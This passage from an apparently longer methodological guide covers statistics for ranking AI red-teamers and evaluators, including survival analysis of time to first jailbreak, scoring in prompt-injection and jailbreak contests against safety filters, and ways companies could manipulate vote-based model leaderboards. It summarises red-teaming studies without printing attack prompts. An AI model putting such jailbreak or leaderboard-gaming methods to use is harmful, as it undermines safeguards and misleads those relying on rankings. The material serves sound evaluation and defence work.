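Each column gives a different order. L comes first by calendar time and cost, K by active hours and J by attempts. Calendar time matters to a buyer with a release date. Attempts matter if the target's developer limits or monitors them, since a red-teamer who needs 9,000 attempts may be blocked long before succeeding. Active hours are a reasonable measure of human effort but a poor one for software, because an operator can run 100 copies at once and finish much sooner. Cost is usually the fairest of the four for comparing people with software, if it includes the staff who set up the software.

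### Searches that end without a failure

Suppose a red-teamer runs five searches. Three find a failure, after 2, 5 and 10 hours, and two end without one, after 8 and 20 hours. The last two are *censored*, meaning we know only that the time needed to find a failure is longer than the time spent.

The three successes average 5.7 hours, which is too short because it leaves out the searches that proved hardest. A weaker red-teamer could look better by this measure. Someone who finds one failure after 3 hours, and nothing in four other searches of 20 hours each, averages 3 hours. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), which describes a public contest to attack an email assistant, has the same problem because its average number of attempts before a team's first success includes only the teams that succeeded.

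Survival analysis solves the problem by counting each empty search for as long as it lasted. Medical statisticians use it for patients who leave a study before it ends. The Kaplan–Meier method, from 1958, estimates the chance that a search has still found nothing after a given time. Whenever a search succeeds, the method multiplies the current estimate by the share of ongoing searches that did not succeed at that moment:

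| Time of discovery | Searches still going | Chance of no failure so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 5 | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| 5 hours | 4 | 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.6 |
| 10 hours | 2 | 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.3 |

The search that stopped at 8 hours counts as ongoing in the first two rows but not in the last. The median is the time when the chance first falls to 0.5 or below, which is 10 hours here.

An ordinary mean is impossible to calculate, since nobody knows how long the 20-hour search would have taken. The organiser can instead calculate the *restricted mean*, the average time spent if every search stops at its first failure or at 20 hours. It equals the area under the curve:

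2 × 1 + 3 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.3 = 10.4 hours

The weaker red-teamer's restricted mean is 3 × 1 + 17 × 0.8 = 16.6 hours, so the ranking is now correct. But with only five searches, the 10.4-hour estimate has a standard error of about 3.3 hours.

The method also assumes that the search abandoned at 8 hours was no less likely to succeed than those that continued. This is plausible if the red-teamer stopped because their shift ended, but not if they ran out of ideas. The restricted mean is 11.4 hours if that search would have found nothing by 20 hours, and 9.0 hours if it was about to succeed. An organiser can avoid this uncertainty by requiring everyone to continue until they succeed or reach the same time limit.

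### Separating the red-teamer from the target

Restricted means are comparable only if red-teamers face similar targets. A hazard model corrects for differences between targets in much the same way as the Rasch model does for right-or-wrong verdicts. The *hazard* is the rate at which a search finds its first failure, given that it has found none so far. A simple version of the model is:

ln(hazard) = ln(baseline hazard) + red-teamer's skill − target's strength − extra strength of the target's version

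Suppose the baseline hazard is 0.10 per hour, so an average red-teamer needs a mean of 10 hours against the reference version of a target. A red-teamer with a skill of 0.7 has twice the hazard (e^0.7 ≈ 2). If the developer releases a new version with an extra strength of 1.1, everyone's hazard falls to about a third. The skilled red-teamer then needs about 15 hours on average, which looks worse than the average red-teamer's 10 hours against the reference version. The model recovers the correct order if enough people have attacked both versions, or if other overlaps link them.

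The Cox model, published in 1972, lets the baseline rise or fall freely during a search, because it compares only red-teamers who have been searching equally long. Suppose three people have each spent four hours on a target without success, and their hazards are in the ratio 2 : 1 : 1. If one of them now finds a failure, the chance that it is the one with the highest hazard is 2/(2 + 1 + 1) = 50%, whatever the baseline. The software chooses the skill values that make the actual discoveries most probable. Giving each target its own baseline, which statisticians call stratifying, also allows for targets that are hard in different ways.

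The Cox model assumes that one red-teamer's advantage over another stays the same throughout a search. But an automated red-teamer may find most of what it can in the first hour, while a person spends that hour learning how the target behaves and then overtakes it. Giving each red-teamer a single skill value would hide this change. The organiser can check for it by plotting both Kaplan–Meier curves. If they cross, it is better to publish restricted means for several budgets.

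### Time to first jailbreak

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applies these methods to automated red-teaming. In this study, a jailbreak means getting an AI agent to complete every step of a harmful task. The red-teaming program tries up to ten strategies on each task, with up to ten conversational turns per strategy, and stops at the first success. "Time" is the number of strategies tried, and tasks on which all ten fail are censored.

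Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery summarises the results by adding up the share of tasks jailbroken after one strategy, after two, and so on up to ten. This equals the average score per task, where a task scores 10 if the first strategy jailbreaks it, 1 if only the tenth does, and 0 if none do. Two red-teamers with the same 50% success rate would score 5.0 and 0.5 if one always succeeded with the first strategy and the other always with the tenth.

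Talokar and colleagues used this measure to compare five targets attacked by one program, but an organiser could also use it to compare red-teamers on the same targets. The five targets ranked in much the same order at every budget, so timing added little to that ranking. Because every unsuccessful search had the same limit of ten strategies, the Kaplan–Meier estimate gives the same result as a running count of successes. The Kaplan–Meier method becomes necessary when unsuccessful searches stop at different points, as they usually do when people run them.

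The study also uses a Cox model stratified by task to test whether the language of the conversation matters. For one target, Qwen3-Next, the hazard in Telugu was between 0.44 and 0.74 times the hazard in English (95% interval). An organiser could use the same kind of model to compare two red-teamers instead of two languages.

Counting strategies ignores their length, which may be one turn or ten, so a red-teamer who uses long conversations will look as efficient as one who uses short ones.

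### Estimating the hours people spend

People's working time is harder to measure than software's running time because people think, read and take breaks between attempts. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how many hours people spent testing filters that Anthropic had built around one of its models. HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to report security flaws, helped recruit the participants. Sharma and colleagues considered 183 of them active.

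The researchers divided the query logs into time slots of equal length and counted a participant as working in any slot with at least one query. The slot length greatly affects the estimate of time worked. If somebody sends queries at 9:02, 9:10 and 9:50, five-minute slots give 15 minutes of work, while half-hour slots give an hour. The researchers therefore asked participants how many hours they had worked, and picked the slot length that best matched the total of the 69 replies.

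This gave an estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The usual method of resampling the replies produces intervals that are far too narrow. When the researchers tested it on replies they had set aside, they needed a nominal 99.9% interval to cover the true total 90% of the time. They also warn that people may overstate their hours, which would make the estimate too high.

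Errors in individuals' hours can cancel out in a total, but they can still distort a ranking. Because everyone gets the same slot length, a person who plans for an hour between queries is credited with too little work and looks faster than they are. Someone who sends a quick query every half-hour while doing other things looks slower than they are. An organiser who wants to rank people by hours should ask them to start and stop a timer, and should use the logs only to check for implausible claims.

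No participant achieved the main goal, which was to find a single method that would get the model to answer all ten forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. Every search for such a method was therefore censored, so time to success could not be used to rank anybody. If all the hours were equally productive, zero successes in 4,720 hours would be consistent with a true rate of up to about one per 1,600 hours. A ranking by time also needs an easier goal, such as getting answers to five of the ten questions.

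### When attempts and hours disagree

A follow-up study, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), compares four filter systems. It counts a "high-risk" failure when one method gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | High-risk failures | Queries | Failures per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
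| Exchange filter | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 |
| Two-stage filter | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |
| Production filter | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 |

The exchange and two-stage filters are equally strong when measured by attempts, but the exchange filter is stronger when measured by time. The people who found the two-stage filter's failures reported taking 33 hours on average. One of the exchange filter's two failures took 100 hours to find, so its average must be at least 50 hours. Two red-teamers with equal success rates per attempt could also rank differently by time if one works much faster.

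But these averages again cover only successful searches. One participant took 30 hours to find the production filter's single failure, while all participants together spent an estimated 1,736 hours on that system. We can infer little from that one search about how long a typical participant would need. Cunningham and colleagues sensibly use failures per query as their main measure, because discovery times depend more on how much people searched.

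Even that measure is imprecise with so few failures. If the production filter and the previous generation were equally strong, the production filter would have had at most one of their 14 combined failures about 15% of the time. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half the questions before testing the last two systems. A ranking of individual red-teamers based on one or two discoveries each would be even less reliable.

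### Late starts and slow solving

A contest clock often measures when people were free. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, show how large this effect can be. They analysed a ten-day contest with 11 challenges that HackerOne and the training platform Hack The Box ran in September 2025. Of 504 registrants, 217 were active, meaning that they solved at least one challenge. The researchers measured the time to each one's first solution in two ways:

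| | From the contest's opening | From first launching a challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to first solution | 13.6 hours | 0.32 hours |
| Solved within 1 hour | 40 | 158 |
| Took more than 24 hours | 68 | 11 |

The typical active player solved their first challenge about 19 minutes after starting. Measured from the contest's opening, 68 players took more than a day, but 57 of them solved their first challenge within a day of launching one. Ranking players by time since the opening would mostly have rewarded those who started early.

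The second clock is also flawed. It keeps running while people sleep or work on something else, and it makes anyone who heard about a solution before launching the challenge look faster. The figures also leave out everybody who launched a challenge but never solved one, so even the 19-minute average covers only successes.

The final challenge shows how many searches such figures can omit. Of the 217 active teams, 170 launched it and 74 solved it. Any estimate of the time needed should include the other 96 searches as censored, but not the 47 teams that never launched the challenge. All 47 had solved fewer than ten challenges, and of the 46 teams at that level that did launch the final one, only one solved it, so the 47 weren't a random group. To compare all teams on the hardest challenge, an organiser has to require all of them to try it.

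### Rewarding whoever finds a failure first

Many contests give extra points to the first person to find a flaw. Suppose P starts when the contest opens and takes six hours to find one, while Q starts 12 hours later and takes one hour to find the same flaw. P gets the bonus, although Q was six times as fast. People with free time at the opening, a convenient time zone or early access to the target have an advantage unrelated to skill.

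The 2024 SaTML contest, in which teams attacked each other's defences, ran into this problem. SaTML 2024 LLMs CTF's *Scoring rules, start time of the Evaluation phase, and other information* (2024) originally gave a 20% bonus to the first team to break a defence. Less than a day before the attacks began, the organisers acknowledged in SaTML 2024 LLMs CTF's *Slight scoring change, other reminders* (2024) that the best strategy was to wait for the opening second, because many defences were easy and the first correct answer earned 100 points more than one a few minutes later. Some teams might have had no chance at certain bonuses because of where they lived, and the organisers feared the rush would crash their server.

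They changed the rule so that the bonus for later teams fell gradually over many hours. If four teams broke a defence within the first two hours, each would now get between 188 and 200 bonus points. This ended the race for the opening second, but at that rate a team that slept through the first eight hours would still lose about 50 points on a defence.

Programmes that pay for reports of flaws often reward only the first report of each flaw and reject later ones as duplicates. Suppose two red-teamers independently find the same ten failures, and one reports eight of them first. That red-teamer would get credit for eight discoveries and the other for two. A ranking should credit both with ten and compare the time each needed.

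Keeping duplicates also lets an organiser estimate how many failures remain. Suppose one red-teamer finds 12 failures and another finds 10, with 6 in common. The second has found half of the first's failures. If their searches are independent and all failures are equally easy to find, the second has probably found about half of all failures, so there are about 20 in total. Together they have found 16, which leaves about four. The true number is probably higher, because both are likely to find the easy failures first.

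### Points that fall with the number of solvers

Some organisers give more credit for failures that few people find. LLMail-Inject had 40 levels, each with a different combination of task, model and defences. Under Microsoft's official rules, the first team to solve a level earned 40,000 points. Each later place was worth 5% less, down to a minimum of 30,000. The organisers then multiplied every team's points on that level by 0.85 once for each team that had solved it, including the team itself.

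| Teams that solved the level | Points for the first team | Points for the seventh team or later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34,000 | none |
| 10 | 7,875 | 5,906 |
| 20 | 1,550 | 1,163 |

Difficulty therefore mattered far more than speed. The first team to solve a level scored at most a third more than the latecomers, but a level that only one team solved was worth about 22 times as much as coming first on a level that 20 teams solved. The winner, a team of one, did well on both counts. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) reports that it solved 36 levels and was often among the first to do so.

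The number of solvers is a rough measure of difficulty because it also depends on the size of the contest and how many teams try each level. With 50 solvers, the first team's points would fall to about 12, even if another 500 teams had tried and failed. The share of attempting teams that succeed would be a better measure, and a hazard model would be better still. A simpler remedy is to set a minimum point value for each level. In the 2026 SHEcurity CTF, a general security contest, challenges start at 500 points and lose 10 with each solver, but never fall below 100.

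Falling points also make leaks more harmful. If five teams solve a level honestly and another five copy the solution, the first team's score drops from 17,748 to 7,875. The copiers gain points, and the level looks easier than it was. According to *LLMail-Inject*, the competition's rules banned collusion between teams, and the organisers used a blocklist against reused solutions in a second phase.

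### Staggered starts and sealed submissions

Two other changes deal directly with late starts and leaks. With staggered starts, each red-teamer gets a window of, say, 48 hours and is timed from when it opens. With sealed submissions, the organiser keeps solutions and standings secret until everyone has finished, and credits every independent discovery.

| Method | Fair to late starters | Prevents copying | Rewards hard failures |
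|---|---|---|---|
| First-finder bonus | no | no | no |
| Staggered starts | yes | no | no |
| Sealed submissions | no | partly | no |
| Points that fall with solvers | no | no | yes |

Staggered starts need sealed submissions, because otherwise late starters can learn from early ones. The standings also need to be secret, since a live leaderboard shows which targets can be broken. If the organiser assigns the start windows at random, they can also test for leaks. Red-teamers in the late windows should be no faster on average than those in the early ones, so if they are much faster, a solution has probably spread.

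Sealing must not delay the repair of a dangerous failure. The organiser can tell the developer about it privately and continue the contest on a saved copy of the target.

### When speed should count

Speed should count towards the main ranking if the buyer has a fixed budget or deadline. The simplest measure is the share of goals reached within that limit, which penalises anyone too slow to finish. The restricted mean also gives credit for every hour saved.

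That reward can put a shallow searcher ahead of a thorough one. Suppose one red-teamer reaches 60% of goals after one hour each and never reaches the rest, while another reaches 80% after 12 hours each. With a limit of 20 hours, their restricted means are:

Fast: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 20 = 8.6 hours

Thorough: 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 20 = 13.6 hours

The fast red-teamer ranks higher, but the order reverses if the limit is more than 45 hours. A developer who wants a quick check before each minor update might prefer the fast one. The thorough one is better before a major release, when a missed failure could do serious damage. If buyers have different needs, the organiser should rank by the share of goals reached and report the time separately.

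Speed also belongs in a separate column when the organiser can't measure it fairly, for instance because people started at different times or some could afford more computing power. In these cases it should at most break ties. In GSMA's red-teaming contest, the time of the last successful task is the final tie-break, after success rate.

In every case, the first failure counted must be one the buyer cares about. Otherwise, a red-teamer who reports a trivial flaw after ten minutes would outrank one who finds a severe flaw after three hours. The organiser can set a minimum severity in advance, or time each severity level separately and continue the search after the first minor find.

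## Reporting, testing and protecting the ranking

Even after adjusting every score, an organiser can publish a misleading ranking, because the gaps between evaluators are often no larger than chance would produce. Participants also have a reason to manipulate the ranking once money or reputation depends on it.

### How many items a ranking needs

Suppose two evaluators are truly right 80% and 75% of the time. The organiser wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap, which statisticians call 80% power, and accepts a 5% chance of declaring a gap between two equally good evaluators. If the two judge separate items, each needs:

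(1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance of the first + variance of the second) / gap²

The variance of a right-or-wrong verdict is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.16 for the first evaluator and 0.1875 for the second:

7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090 items each

If both judge the same items, an unusually hard item lowers both scores and largely cancels out of the comparison. The organiser can then subtract twice the covariance of their results. With a correlation of 0.5, this is 2 × 0.5 × √(0.16 × 0.1875) = 0.173:

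7.85 × (0.3475 − 0.173) / 0.05² ≈ 550 items

On about 450 of these items, both evaluators are right or both are wrong. The comparison depends on the other 100 or so, where only one evaluator is right, and the better evaluator is right on about 62 of them.

| True accuracies | Separate items, each | Same items, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 70% | 290 | 147 |
| 80% and 75% | 1,090 | 550 |
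| 80% and 78% | 6,510 | 3,260 |

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a general version of this formula for comparing language models and suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000 questions. Smaller panels can detect only large gaps. In the earlier design for 12 evaluators, evaluators 1 and 2 share all 70 of their items, but the gap between them would have to be about 15 points for an 80% chance of detecting it.

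The organiser can have an LLM judge answer each item several times and average the results. In Miller's example with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest reliably detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further repeats help less and less, because they remove only the randomness in the judge's answers, not the luck of which items the organiser picked. Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature setting to reduce this randomness, because that changes the model being measured. In one of his examples, doing so raises a model's expected accuracy on true-or-false questions from two-thirds to three-quarters.

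### Why related items count for less

The formula assumes that items are independent, but questions about the same text are not. Miller reports a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34, so the questions gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

In the earlier example, taking five items from each transcript multiplied the variance by 2.2. If the same holds for the difference between two evaluators, they need about 1,200 items instead of 550.

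Organisers who ignore this publish error bars too short. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If a standard error is half its proper size, an interval labelled 95% contains the true value about 67% of the time. The usual remedy is to recalculate the ranking many times from random samples of whole transcripts instead of single items. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) handles grouped items, comparisons on shared items and corrections for multiple tests.

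### Intervals for ranks

An interval for a score shows how precisely the organiser has measured one evaluator, while an interval for a rank also depends on the other evaluators' scores. If an evaluator's accuracy is known to within three points, the rank may still be uncertain when five rivals have similar scores, but it may be clear when no rival is close.

Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996) stressed in *League Tables and Their Limitations* the need to account for uncertainty when comparing institutions such as schools and hospitals. Marshall and Spiegelhalter concluded in *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics* that institutional ranks are extremely unreliable, and that comparisons can unjustifiably penalise or credit institutions with few cases.

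*csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to calculate intervals for ranks. The organiser tests the difference between every pair of evaluators. If two of eight evaluators are clearly better than D and three are clearly worse, D's rank is between third and fifth.

In the following example, eight evaluators judge the same 500 items, and the difference in accuracy between any two has a standard error of about 1.8 points.

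| Evaluator | Accuracy | 95% interval for accuracy | Possible ranks | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 85–91% | 1–3 | 1 |
| B | 86% | 83–89% | 1–4 | 1 |
| C | 84% | 81–87% | 1–6 | 1 |
| D | 81% | 78–84% | 2–6 | 2 |
| E | 80% | 76–84% | 3–6 | 2 |
| F | 79% | 75–83% | 3–7 | 2 |
| G | 74% | 70–78% | 6–8 | 3 |
| H | 72% | 68–76% | 7–8 | 3 |

"Clearly better" needs a stricter standard here than in a single comparison because eight evaluators form 28 pairs. If all eight were equally good, testing each pair at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false difference about half the time. The organiser can find the right standard by simulating eight equally good evaluators with random errors thousands of times and recording the largest gap between any two, in standard errors, each time. Only 5% of these largest gaps exceed 3.03 standard errors, so the table counts a difference as clear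 if it is more than 3.03 × 1.8 = 5.5 points.

A buyer who decided before seeing the results to ask only about F would need just seven comparisons. This would lower the threshold to about 4.7 points and narrow F's interval from 3–7 to 4–6.

Overlapping score intervals are a poor guide to rank. The intervals for B and E overlap, but B is clearly better. Both judged the same items, so much of the luck in their scores is shared and cancels out when the scores are compared directly.

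Some buyers only want to know which evaluator might be the best. Based on these data, it could be A, B or C. Six of the eight could belong to the top three, so advertising someone as "a top-three evaluator" would give buyers little information.

### Evaluators with few items

Suppose a newcomer is right on 18 of 20 items (90%) and an established evaluator is right on 425 of 500 (85%). Suppose also that evaluators' true accuracy averages 75%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The newcomer's high score is probably mostly luck, since few evaluators have a true accuracy of 90% and a score on 20 items has a standard error of nearly 10 points.

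Shrinkage pulls each score towards the average, and pulls harder when there are fewer items:

shrunken score = average + weight × (score − average)

weight = variance of true accuracies / (variance of true accuracies + variance of the score's error)

Newcomer: weight 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.0094) = 0.21, so 75% + 0.21 × 15 = 78.2%

Established: weight 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.0004) = 0.87, so 75% + 0.87 × 10 = 83.7%

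After shrinkage, the established evaluator ranks above the newcomer. The shrunken scores are better predictions on average, but they're unfair to a newcomer who really is excellent, so the organiser should also publish the raw counts and offer newcomers more items. Shrinkage also raises the scores of bad newcomers, which gives them a reason to stop after a few items or return under a new name. Requiring a minimum number of items for a ranked place removes that incentive.

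An evaluator's score also depends on which average the organiser shrinks it towards. If the organiser uses one average for human experts and another for LLM judges, a human and an LLM with identical records can get different scores.

### Reporting tiers

A numbered list from 1 to 8 would suggest that A is better than B and that D is better than E, which the data do not show. Grouping evaluators into tiers avoids most of these unsupported comparisons. In the example, the first tier contains everyone who is not clearly worse than A. The organiser then forms the next tier in the same way, starting from D, the best remaining evaluator. Listing names alphabetically within a tier keeps readers from treating the order as a ranking.

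Tiers still exaggerate some differences. C is in the first tier and D in the second, but only three points separate them, well short of the 5.5 needed. Being in the same tier also doesn't prove that two evaluators are equally good. Publishing the result for each pair lets a buyer choosing between C and D see that there is little evidence of a difference between them.

If a buyer only needs an evaluator who is good enough, the organiser can instead compare each one with a fixed standard. In the same data, evaluators A to E exceed 75% accuracy by more than chance would explain, even after correcting for testing eight people.

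### Tests for the ranking itself

The organiser can test the ranking by hiding a random fifth of the verdicts, calculating the ranking from the rest, and predicting the hidden ones. If several items concern the same transcript, it is better to hide all of an evaluator's verdicts on that transcript together. Otherwise the model can use the evaluator's other answers about the transcript, which makes the test too easy.

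The predictions should beat those of a simpler model that knows how hard each item is but treats all evaluators as equally able. If they don't, there is no evidence that the ranking measures skill. The improvement will look small even when the ranking is good. Suppose two evaluators are right 85% and 75% of the time. Predicting 80% for both gives an average Brier score of 0.1600, and predicting each one's true accuracy gives 0.1575. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 2,000 hidden verdicts.

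Next, the organiser can remove each anchor, each block of items and each family of LLM judges in turn, and check which evaluators change position. Removing data always adds some noise, so the organiser should compare each result with the effect of removing the same amount of data at random. If dropping one anchor moves an evaluator between tiers and dropping other single items does not, the organiser should inspect that anchor.

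The tiers should also be similar under all three adjustment methods described earlier. This check can't detect a bad answer key, though, because all three methods use the same one.

Organisers can also check the ranking with controls whose result is known in advance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* compares two samples of the same model, so any apparent difference must be a false alarm. An organiser could similarly enter one LLM judge twice under different names, along with a deliberately weakened copy. The identical entries should land in the same tier, and the weakened copy should rank lower if the organiser has used enough items.

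The hardest test is to publish the ranking and then check whether it predicts results on a later set of items, ideally from different writers. Medical rankings have often been poor predictors of later results. *Annual league tables of mortality in neonatal intensive care units* followed nine units for six years and found that their ranks fluctuated substantially from year to year.

Evaluators' scores will fluctuate somewhat between rounds even when nobody's skill changes. Suppose true accuracies average around 80%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If evaluators judge 500 items in each round, their scores in two rounds should correlate at about 0.89. With 50 items per round, the expected correlation is only 0.44. An organiser should calculate the expected correlation first and treat only a clearly lower observed correlation as a sign that something else is wrong.

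### Choosing favourable items

Evaluators who can pick their items have a reason to avoid uncertain ones, even when their judgment is perfect. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove this for the average Brier score. Suppose an evaluator's average is 0.09 and they know that a model has exactly a 20% chance of failing a test. If they say 20%, their expected score is 0.16, which would worsen their average. To keep their average low, they should skip every question whose true probability is between 10% and 90%, including most of the questions on which a buyer needs advice.

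Subtracting the crowd's score still leaves evaluators a reason to skip some questions. If the crowd says 5% and the evaluator knows the answer is no, the evaluator can beat the crowd by only 0.0025. Someone who usually beats it by 0.05 would lower their average lead by answering. Adding up the leads instead of averaging them removes this reason to skip, but it rewards people for answering more questions. Sempere and Lawsen found that at least one of the top ten forecasters on the Metaculus platform did worse per question than the community's combined forecast.

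As with right-or-wrong verdicts, the best defence against selective skipping is to assign the questions. Where that's impossible, Sempere and Lawsen suggest giving evaluators the crowd's median forecast on every question they skip, so that skipping gives them no advantage over the crowd.

### Entering many variants

A company can enter ten slightly different versions of an LLM judge and advertise the best. If all ten are right 80% of the time, judge the same 500 items, and have results that correlate at 0.5, the best will average about 82% through luck alone. The organiser can publish every variant's result, retest the winner on new items, and require companies to name their main entry in advance.

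Extra accounts can also distort the difficulty adjustment. Suppose ten honest evaluators get 80% of a block right, and somebody adds five puppet accounts that get everything wrong. The block's average falls to 53%, so everyone who judged it honestly gains about 27 points in difficulty-adjusted score. The puppets' owner gains the most relative to rivals when few of them judged the same block.

The Rasch model can attribute the failures of puppets that fail everywhere to low ability rather than to item difficulty. Puppets that do well on other items and fail only on that block are more likely to distort its difficulty estimates. Checking identities helps, and so does estimating difficulty only from a trusted panel.

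### Withholding knowledge from rivals

When rewards depend on rank, people who help a rival risk lowering their own reward. A red-teamer who discovers a new kind of weakness may keep it secret until the contest ends, and an evaluator who notices that a common test is misleading may say nothing. A bonus for the first person to find a weakness can encourage people to rush their reports.

Sempere and Lawsen found that the top ten Metaculus forecasters left comments on a median of about 9% of the questions they forecast. Some may have lacked the time, but one top-ten forecaster said they had commented less after realising that sharing was against their interests, especially in tournaments with prizes.

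One remedy is to reward a whole group for the accuracy of its combined forecast, which gives its members a reason to share what they know. This makes individuals harder to rank, so an organiser might use group rewards for paid work and individual tests for the ranking. A second remedy is to pay separately for useful explanations. Sempere and Lawsen also propose a score that combines the forecaster's accuracy with the crowd's. This encourages sharing only if the organiser pays each person directly according to the score. If the organiser instead uses the score to divide a fixed prize, helping a rival again reduces the forecaster's own share.

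### When only first place pays

The Brier score rewards honesty if evaluators want the best expected score, but it may not if they only want to beat their rivals. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters and one event. Applied to AI evaluation, one evaluator believes a model has an 80% chance of failing a test, and a rival believes the chance is 90%.

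If both evaluators are honest, the first wins only if the model passes, which they think has a 20% chance. If the first evaluator instead reports a 95% chance of failure, they win whenever the model fails, which they think has an 80% chance. This quadruples their chance of winning, even though it worsens their expected Brier score from 0.160 to 0.183.

Real competitors think this way. Witkowski and colleagues quote the winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results, who modelled what his competitors were likely to submit and then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

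Forecasters have more reason to exaggerate when there are few questions. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a ten-question tournament with a prize for the top five. Skilled forecasters who moved their most uncertain answer to 0% or 100% did best. Honest skilled forecasters reached the top five less often than unskilled ones, whose larger errors sometimes helped them. In a separate simulation, with questions about quantities instead of yes-or-no events, the incentive to distort a single answer was much weaker after about ten questions.

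Witkowski and colleagues prove that no rule without randomness can always make honesty strictly better than every alternative. There are only so many possible winners but infinitely many probabilities to report, so different reports must sometimes lead to the same result. Their solution is a lottery for each question. With *n* evaluators, and a score equal to 1 minus the Brier score, each evaluator's chance of winning is:

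1/*n* + (own score − average score of the others)/*n*

In the example, the first evaluator expects to win with a 50.5% chance if they report 80% and a 49.4% chance if they report 95%, so the honest report of 80% is better. The organiser can rank evaluators by how many of these lotteries they win. Honest reporting is still the best strategy if evaluators regard the questions as unrelated, and with enough questions the most accurate evaluator will almost certainly come first.

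Lotteries can require a very large number of questions. If two evaluators' average Brier scores differ by 0.02, the better one wins 51% of the lotteries, and the organiser would need about 20,000 questions to detect the difference reliably. Comparing the Brier scores directly would take about 440 questions, if the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.15. Most organisers would find it more practical to pay everyone according to their Brier score and use many questions. Publishing tiers instead of a single winner also helps, though an evaluator just below a boundary still has a reason to gamble.

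Even without a prize, a scoring rule can encourage exaggeration if it handles questions that close early badly. Suppose users have a 10% chance of reporting a serious failure within two weeks, and otherwise nothing will happen all year. The question closes as soon as a failure occurs. If the organiser averages Brier scores over the days the question was open, the first two weeks make up the whole score if there is a failure, but only 2/52 of it if there isn't. Sempere and Lawsen show that a forecaster who believes 10% then gets the best expected score by reporting 74% during those two weeks. They found this flaw in the scoring of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The organiser can fix it by weighting each day by the question's planned length.

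### Manipulating Bradley–Terry leaderboards

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, study how a dishonest company could raise its model on a public ranking based on users' votes. They used over 100,000 votes on 55 models from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, and simulated three kinds of manipulation:

| Manipulation | What the company does | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|
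| Strategic voting | Votes to help its model, including in contests between two other models | 20 places |
| Strategic nomination | Enters up to ten copies of another model that its own model beats unusually often | 15 places |
| Strategic prompting | Asks questions in a language or subject that suits its model | 15 places |

Combining nomination and prompting raised one model by 45 places. Strategic voting and prompting could each add as many as 10,000 votes, about 10% of the total, but fewer than 2,000 could be enough to raise a model two or three places.

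Nomination works because the Bradley–Terry model ranks competitors by their results against the whole field. Suppose B beats A in 60% of contests, A beats C in 75%, and B beats C in 65%. If every pair meets equally often, B ranks first:

A: (40% + 75%)/2 = 57.5%

B: (60% + 65%)/2 = 62.5%

Now somebody enters two copies of C:

A: (40% + 3 × 75%)/4 = 66.3%

B: (60% + 3 × 65%)/4 = 63.8%

A moves into first place without any change in how A and B perform. If the Bradley–Terry model described these contests exactly, the copies wouldn't change the order. They change it here because A is unusually good against C, and the model can't represent that with a single strength for each competitor.

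Existing rankings may already contain milder versions of this effect. Fleisig and colleagues found that including or excluding a family of models could move other models by up to four places relative to one another. Removing the same number of contests at random explained some of these shifts but not all.

Strategic voting requires the company to recognise anonymous models, and the main simulation results assume that it can. Fleisig and colleagues also did not test their findings on a live ranking. The number of dishonest votes needed to move a model grows roughly in proportion to the total, and LMArena's main text ranking has over five million votes. Models just below a cluster of close rivals were among the easiest to move, because a small gain in score carries them past several others. If the ranking grouped models into tiers, many of these moves would not change a model's tier.

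The possible defences are also imperfect. Giving more weight to wins by strong models cut the largest rise a model could gain through nomination from 15 places to 8, but slightly increased the average possible rise, from 2.74 places to 2.81. Grouping similar prompts and giving the groups equal weight should limit strategic prompting. Fleisig and colleagues suggest limiting strategic voting by verifying voters and looking for people whose votes always help the same model.

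How much of this applies to evaluators depends on where the answer key comes from. If it comes from planted failures or independent experts, evaluators can't change it by voting. If the organiser infers the key from agreement among evaluators, entering copies of one LLM judge works much like strategic nomination. The organiser should therefore count judges built on the same model as one judge.

Participants who can propose items or choose targets can do something close to strategic prompting. An evaluator could submit many cases in their own speciality, and a red-teamer could steer a contest towards the kind of target they know how to break. Fixed quotas for each subject and type of target prevent this. If buyers vote on which of two evaluators wrote the better report, all three kinds of manipulation apply directly.

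### What to publish beside the ranking

- The mix of items the ranking assumes and, for red-teamers, the budget and the definition of success.
- The source of the answer key and its estimated error rate.
- The number of items and of independent groups of items, how the organiser assigned them, and which ones each participant skipped.
- Each participant's raw result, adjusted score, margin of error, rank interval and tier.
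- The adjustment method, and who changes tier under the alternatives.
- The results of the tests on hidden and later items, including failures.
- The dates of the work and the exact versions of the LLM judges, automated red-teamers and targets.
- Every variant that each company entered, including those it withdrew.
- How the organiser rewards participants, and who pays the organiser.
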